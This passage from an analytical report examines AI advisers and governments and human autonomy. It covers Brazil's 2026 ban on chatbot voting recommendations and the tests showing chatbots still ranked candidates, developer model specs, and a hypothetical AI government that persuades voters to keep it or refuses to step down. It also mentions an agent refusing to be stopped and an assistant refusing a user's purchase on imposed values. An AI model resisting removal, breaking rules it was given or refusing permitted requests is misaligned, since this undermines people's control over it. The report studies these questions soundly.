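Suppose Ruth's country elects an AI government, an idea that a Forethought podcast discusses as "President Claude". The AI government faces an election every four years, and courts can strike down its decisions. If voters can really remove it, it dominates them no more than a human government does. Sparrow's objection would then not apply, and the country would get better decisions on hospitals and floods.

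Whether voters can remove a governing AI depends on more than the constitution. The AI might be able to persuade most of them to keep it, as current models can already out-argue champion debaters. After 20 years, there might also be nobody left who knows how to run the treasury. Voters could then remove the AI only if they had another one to replace it. If every candidate came from the same company, the election would change little.

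Elections also limit what supporters of a handover could gain. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to resist the most important moral advice most strongly. If the AI spent a tenth of the budget on wild animals because that was right, it would probably lose the next election. To stay in office, the AI would have to avoid such spending, as human politicians do.

### A government that never errs

Now suppose nobody can remove the AI, but it never makes a mistake. People know this for certain, so they don't live in fear or try to please it. It cares what they want, and if Ruth's neighbours need the evening bus, it keeps the bus running. By this report's definition, they might have more influence than in a democracy, because their wants reliably change what happens, whereas a single vote hardly ever does. Pettit would still call them unfree, because they get the bus only because the AI decides to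 listen, and Ruth can't insist on anything.

Many people would give up that kind of freedom if the alternative were a human government that blunders into a war, and it is hard to call them irrational. Sparrow's argument shows that they would be giving something up, but it leaves open whether they should accept a war to keep it.

Letting an AI decide looks worse for questions that have no single right answer. If better buses and lower taxes are equally reasonable choices, an AI that never errs can't choose more correctly than the voters, so they gain nothing by letting it choose. The AI would presumably see this and leave the decision to them, but they would still be deciding only with its permission.

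No real government could meet these terms. People would have to know that the AI was infallible, and on ethical questions they have no known correct answers to check it against. They would have to rely on its record, which can show that it has governed well so far but not that it always will.

### A government that an earlier generation chose

Suppose instead that 80% of voters freely chose the AI in a referendum 30 years ago, after a long and honest debate, and agreed that the decision would be permanent. It has governed well ever since. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80, nearly half of them were too young to vote then and never consented, and neither did those who voted against the AI.

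The founders' choice doesn't give today's citizens control. Bob doesn't dominate Andrea, because he answers to her and she can have her keys back tomorrow. If she had freely told him to keep them forever, she would still have put herself in his power. She also had no right to give him the keys to her daughter's cupboard.

Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later generations can usually amend them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule can be just as hard to escape, since people have kept harmful institutions going for centuries, and that it isn't obvious whether human or AI rule is riskier. But slaves and colonial subjects sometimes overthrew their human rulers, whereas people might never be able to overthrow a superintelligence that refused to step down.

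Bentham's Bulldog would prefer an early handover to include a legal process for people to take back control. If each generation could hold its own referendum, and the AI could not block the result, the country would be in much the same position as one that elects its AI government. If the AI could block the result but always chose not to, Pettit would still say that people were not free, because they would have a master, even if a kind one.

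## Rules and designs meant to keep people in charge

No AI governs a country yet, and courts, companies and designers can still change the systems that advise people. Some of their measures stop an AI from making or recommending a choice. Others let the AI take part but try to protect people's judgement or let them challenge the result.

### Brazil's ban on voting recommendations

In March 2026, seven months before a general election, Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), changed its campaign rules. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even if a user asks them to. It also bars them from giving opinions on candidates or favouring anyone "directly or indirectly".

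The ban on ranking is broad. If a voter tells a chatbot her views and asks which party comes closest, it can't lawfully name one. Even a plain list of candidates has to put somebody first, and in May courts had still not settled what counts as ranking.

The court relies partly on the companies to police themselves. In July it issued *Portaria nº 463* (2026), an order specifying what their plans for complying with the election rules must include. The federal prosecutors' office, the MPF (2026), says it also agreed to receive test results from ITS Rio, a technology institute, and to contact companies whose chatbots broke the rules.

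### What chatbots did after the ban

A few weeks later, the news agency AFP asked chatbots who the best candidates were, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked them. ChatGPT called Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema the best "technically", although Freitas had already ruled out running, as Swissinfo's *Chatbots de IA geram preocupação de influência antes das eleições brasileiras* (2026) reports.

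The BBC's Brazilian service repeatedly asked chatbots the same three questions, in a test described in Correio Braziliense's *Perguntamos às IAs em quem votar* (2026). The answers depended on how the questions were worded. ChatGPT and Gemini never settled on a single candidate, while Grok repeatedly favoured right-wing politicians. Caio Vieira Machado, a lawyer and researcher at Harvard, told the BBC that a filter may stop a chatbot from recommending any candidate on a list but still let it recommend a party.

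For *Boca de IA* (2026), ITS Rio tested seven chatbots in March and again in May with roughly a dozen questions, such as whom to vote for and which candidate would be best on crime. The table shows how often the chatbots ranked or prioritised candidates.

| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
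| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |

The average rose from 66% to 78%, but this doesn't show that the ban backfired, because Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. It had blocked election questions in March and got a new underlying model in April. Without it, the average fell from 77% to 74%. The samples are also tiny, so Claude's rise comes to about four answers. The comparison may not cleanly separate the periods before and after the ban, because Exame's *Eleições* (2026) reports that the first round of tests ran into April.

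ITS Rio counted any ordering as a ranking, whatever it was based on, so even a chatbot that declined to name the best candidate broke the rule if it then listed the contenders by their poll results. By that strict standard, all seven chatbots still broke the rule in at least some answers two months after it took effect. DeepSeek often declined to recommend anyone and sent voters to official websites, which suggests that companies could do better.

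In August, the campaign group Eko found that chatbots were still making mistakes about the election and sometimes suggesting candidates (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*). Just before the vote in October, a survey by the Brazilian institution FGV found that chatbots avoided recommending anyone. But when they mentioned both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, they named Lula first 98.7% of the time (Caparroz, 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*). Caparroz adds that this isn't a sign of political preference, and the chatbots may simply have started with the sitting president. Still, a ban on recommendations doesn't cover the order of names, which can sway an undecided person on its own.

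### Allowing advice under conditions

In October 2026, the interim head of Israel's Central Elections Committee proposed five voluntary commitments for AI companies in an article published by Mint:

1. Don't recommend a vote, rank parties or score how well they match a user, but do explain and compare their policies.
2. Take facts about voting from current official sources, with links, and present a party's promise as only a promise.
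3. Watch for people who plant misleading material for chatbots to find, and work with election authorities to correct errors while voters can still use the corrections.
4. Never use what people have told an assistant about their money, health or worries to steer their votes.
5. Publish election tests, admit serious failures and give independent researchers access. In Israel, this means testing in Hebrew, Arabic, Russian and English.

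Only the first commitment limits what a voter can ask for. It would stop a chatbot from matching voters with parties, as StemWijzer does for Dutch voters. The other four would make a chatbot safer to consult even if it did recommend parties. The fourth may matter most, because a voter can't tell when an assistant describing a candidate's economic plans is drawing on her fear of losing her job.

Erikson would rather regulate chatbots' voting advice than ban it. Under this proposal, companies would adopt policies on such advice, and independent auditors would check both the policies and the advice. Chatbots would also have to show when and how an advertiser had targeted a political message at the user. This requirement could lead companies to refuse political advertisements altogether, as major platforms did in response to the EU's disclosure rules. It is also unclear who would do the audits.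 Canada, for example, has no suitable agency, so Erikson suggests that universities or civil society groups could do them.

An audit could have caught the failure the Dutch regulator found, because the regulator knew which party matched each set of answers. It would do less for someone like Lauren, the fictional lorry driver to whom different chatbots recommended different parties, because no single recommendation was correct. An auditor could still require the chatbot to tell her that, or to ask her more questions before naming a party.

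### Developers' own rules

In its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), OpenAI told the Brazilian court that its safeguards include a ban on political advertising, automated checks, and training ChatGPT to refuse or redirect prohibited election requests. The plan also relies on the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under that version, ChatGPT should not have its own agenda or steer users by manipulation, by selective emphasis or omission, or by avoiding subjects because they are politically sensitive.

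These aims are hard to reconcile with each other and with Brazilian law. An adviser has to emphasise something, so the rule against selective emphasis makes sense only as a ban on deliberately slanting an answer. The Model Spec also discourages ChatGPT from avoiding political subjects, while the court requires it to withhold some political answers. If an outside app connected to ChatGPT ranks the candidates, OpenAI holds the app's maker responsible, even though the voter sees the ranking inside ChatGPT.

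On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Human agency is one of them, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value and normally treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. This is close to intent alignment, so it faces Mitelut and colleagues' objection that a model can serve people's intentions faithfully while changing them. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it expects more capable models to need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, although outsiders can test detailed rules more easily than judgement.

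Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes between reliance that a user would endorse on reflection and reliance that she would not. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. But if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should take that into account. Anthropic also wants Claude to protect users' independent thinking, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect a whole society.

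Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a code would help if Ruth's agent refused to stop sending job applications. It would do little to limit the influence of her chatbot's advice, because she can already close the chat whenever she likes and still take whatever job it recommends.

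It is hard to tell how well models follow such rules. In the Brazilian tests, ChatGPT ranked candidates in most answers, although OpenAI had trained it not to favour any. Anthropic's models had mixed results in HumanAgencyBench. Both sets of tests looked at what models say, and neither tracked whether users thought more independently as a result.

### Designs that protect judgement

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman and colleagues propose ways to protect competence and authenticity, the two conditions for autonomy. They say designers should specify the AI's role carefully, so that it supports people's skills without replacing them. Designers should also build in "defeaters", signs that the AI may be wrong in a particular case, like the flaws that lead a radiologist to distrust a scan. Finally, they should encourage users to reflect on their decisions, which could help users notice that their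 values are shifting.

Ruth's job offers show what a defeater could add. On her own she is right 60% of the time, and her adviser is right 80% of the time. Suppose one in five of the adviser's answers is no better than a coin toss, the rest are right 87.5% of the time, and the adviser can tell which are which. If it warns her about the doubtful answers, she should decide those cases herself and follow it in the others, which raises her success rate to 82%. Her judgement would matter again in one decision out of five. But if the adviser improves until even its doubtful answers are right more than 60% of the time, the warnings no longer give her a reason to overrule it.

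A general label such as "80% reliable" would help much less, because Ruth still wouldn't know which answers to doubt. *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), by the same three philosophers, argues that the role designers give an AI remains crucial even when the AI reports its own uncertainty.

An adviser can also help people see an answer for themselves. In *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024), Rahij can either tell his friend Sonja that it is raining or point at the window. She learns the same thing both ways, but if he tells her, her belief depends on his being reliable. The paper calls the first method authority and the second inspiration, and argues that AI moral advisers should inspire. An adviser that only gives verdicts may lead people to do the right thing, but it doesn't improve their motives, and they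 won't know what to do without it.

Inspiration also makes a flawed adviser less dangerous. In another example, Rahij knows nothing about Sonja's new paper but jokes that she has messed up the statistics. This makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour advisers that ask questions, much as Koralus does.

But people can learn this way only what they have the patience and ability to work out. Ruth can't check a forecast of a hospital's finances by looking out of a window. People also may not think about the reasons they are given. In the study of moral advice by Landes, Francis and Everett, an AI's good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did. Even people who commit themselves first may give way, as many analysts did in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment.

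### What people want from an AI adviser

In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked members of the public to compare four designs for advice on health and finance. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred an AI to give information without a recommendation, but wanted both from a human expert. This fits with an earlier finding in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) that people think less of human experts who leave the whole decision to them.

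So an adviser that offered only information would give people what they say they want from AI. But in Cheng and colleagues' study of real prompts, many people asked the AI to choose. The two studies covered different people and subjects, which may explain the difference, but someone could also prefer to make her own decisions in general and still want an answer in a particular case.

*AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on a similar gap, between the long-term preferences people express and the immediate desires they often regret. It proposes that AI serve the long-term preferences. For example, Ruth could tell her assistant on a calm afternoon that she wants to make decisions about Daniel herself, and that it should ask her questions if she later demands a verdict. If it then refused to give one, it would be following her instructions, as Bob was when he refused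 Andrea her keys. She would need a way to cancel the arrangement, perhaps with a day's delay, because her long-term wishes can change too.

### Legal protection from manipulation and automated decisions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. These conditions exempt ordinary persuasion, but also much of the influence that might worry people. Ines's adviser could lead her to choose a career in law by mentioning salaries first, without deceiving her, and that career is not obviously a significant harm.

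The Act also puts duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants and those intended to influence how people vote. Among other things, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until then, job applicants rejected by an AI have to rely on older laws.

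The EU's data protection law may be the most useful of these rules. If a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, that person can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The word "solely" could have excluded many decisions, since a recruiter might approve hundreds of AI rejections without reading them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

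Human review doesn't automatically make decisions better. If a reviewer with Ruth's 60% record overruled an AI with her adviser's 80% record whenever they disagreed, the reviewer would turn 32 good decisions in every 100 into bad ones and correct only 12. Review is more useful if the applicant can add information the AI didn't have, for example that she took two years off to care for her mother. It also gives her a person who has to answer for the decision. Review takes time, though, and employers may try to save it by hiring reviewers who almost always agree with the AI.

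### Who should set an adviser's values

A court wrote Brazil's rule, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote their own rules. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the people affected by an AI or experts in ethics should decide its values. They call the first approach democratic and the second epistocratic.

Steingrüber and Baum find two possible arguments for the democratic approach incomplete. The first is that people know best what is good for them, but people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. The second is that large groups judge better than small ones. Condorcet's theorem supports this only when a question has a correct answer, and a main reason for putting moral questions to a vote is doubt about which answer is correct, or whether there is one. And if voting improves judgement, the experts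 could vote among themselves.

Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in an argument about coercion. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers programmed it with a moral objection. The developers are then using the assistant to impose a standard that the user may not share. To turn this into a case for democratic control, its supporters have to defend four claims:

1. Developers can coerce users through an AI's values.
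2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. An expert-led approach could not prevent it.

The first claim depends on what else the user can do. If she can easily buy meat herself or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced her, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. If shops accept orders only through this assistant, the developers may well have coerced her.

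Experts might also justify a refusal with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose there is a 30% chance that buying meat is seriously wrong (a value of −10) and a 70% chance that it is a harmless pleasure (a value of 2). The expected value is −1.6, so under this rule the assistant should refuse, even though buying meat is probably harmless. A user who thinks it is harmless would feel nearly as imposed upon after seeing the calculation.

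The democratic approach has difficulties too. Somebody has to choose the voting procedure before anyone can vote, and people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too vague to guide an AI. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest combining the approaches. For example, the public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any the public missed. Steingrüber and Baum also want people to have a choice of AI systems with different values, so that no single set of values becomes unavoidable.

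Their test demands a stronger justification for Brazil's ban than for one company's refusal to recommend candidates, because the ban binds every provider and leaves a voter with no other chatbot to ask. The court can reply that elections affect everyone, and that voters can still ask a friend or read a newspaper. A choice of chatbots may also offer less variety than it seems to, since models from different companies share many errors and leanings.

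### Whether a superior AI is still worth following

Suppose a rule let Ruth's job adviser give her facts but no recommendation, and the facts raised her success rate from 60% to 70%. She would keep her influence over where she worked, but she would make one more mistake in every ten such decisions than if she had followed the adviser's recommendation. The rule would stop her from deferring to the adviser, but it would give her no reason to think deferring was a mistake.

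For elections, a better answer is for chatbots to give voters facts without recommending a vote. In the earlier example, 1,001 voters who all followed one adviser got the right result only 90% of the time. If a chatbot gave them only facts, and each voter's chance of being right rose from 55% to 60%, the majority would almost never be wrong, as long as their mistakes stayed independent. This supports limits on voting recommendations even when the recommendations are good. But the facts have to be accurate, because one false figure about the levy could mislead most of the voters at once.

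A recommendation is also less useful when no independent standard makes one choice correct. If Ruth is deciding whether to stay with Daniel, questions that help her work out what she wants may serve her better than a recommendation, and she loses no accuracy by using them instead.

The remaining cases are private decisions with a right answer, such as which treatment is more likely to cure her. Audits can check whether an adviser deserves its reputation, defeaters (reasons to doubt the adviser) can alert her when it doesn't, and practice can preserve her ability to judge. If the adviser is still better even then, she will give something up by deciding for herself, like the people who gave up money to choose between meaningless shapes. An optional setting would let her accept that loss when she wanted to, whereas a ban would impose it on everyone.
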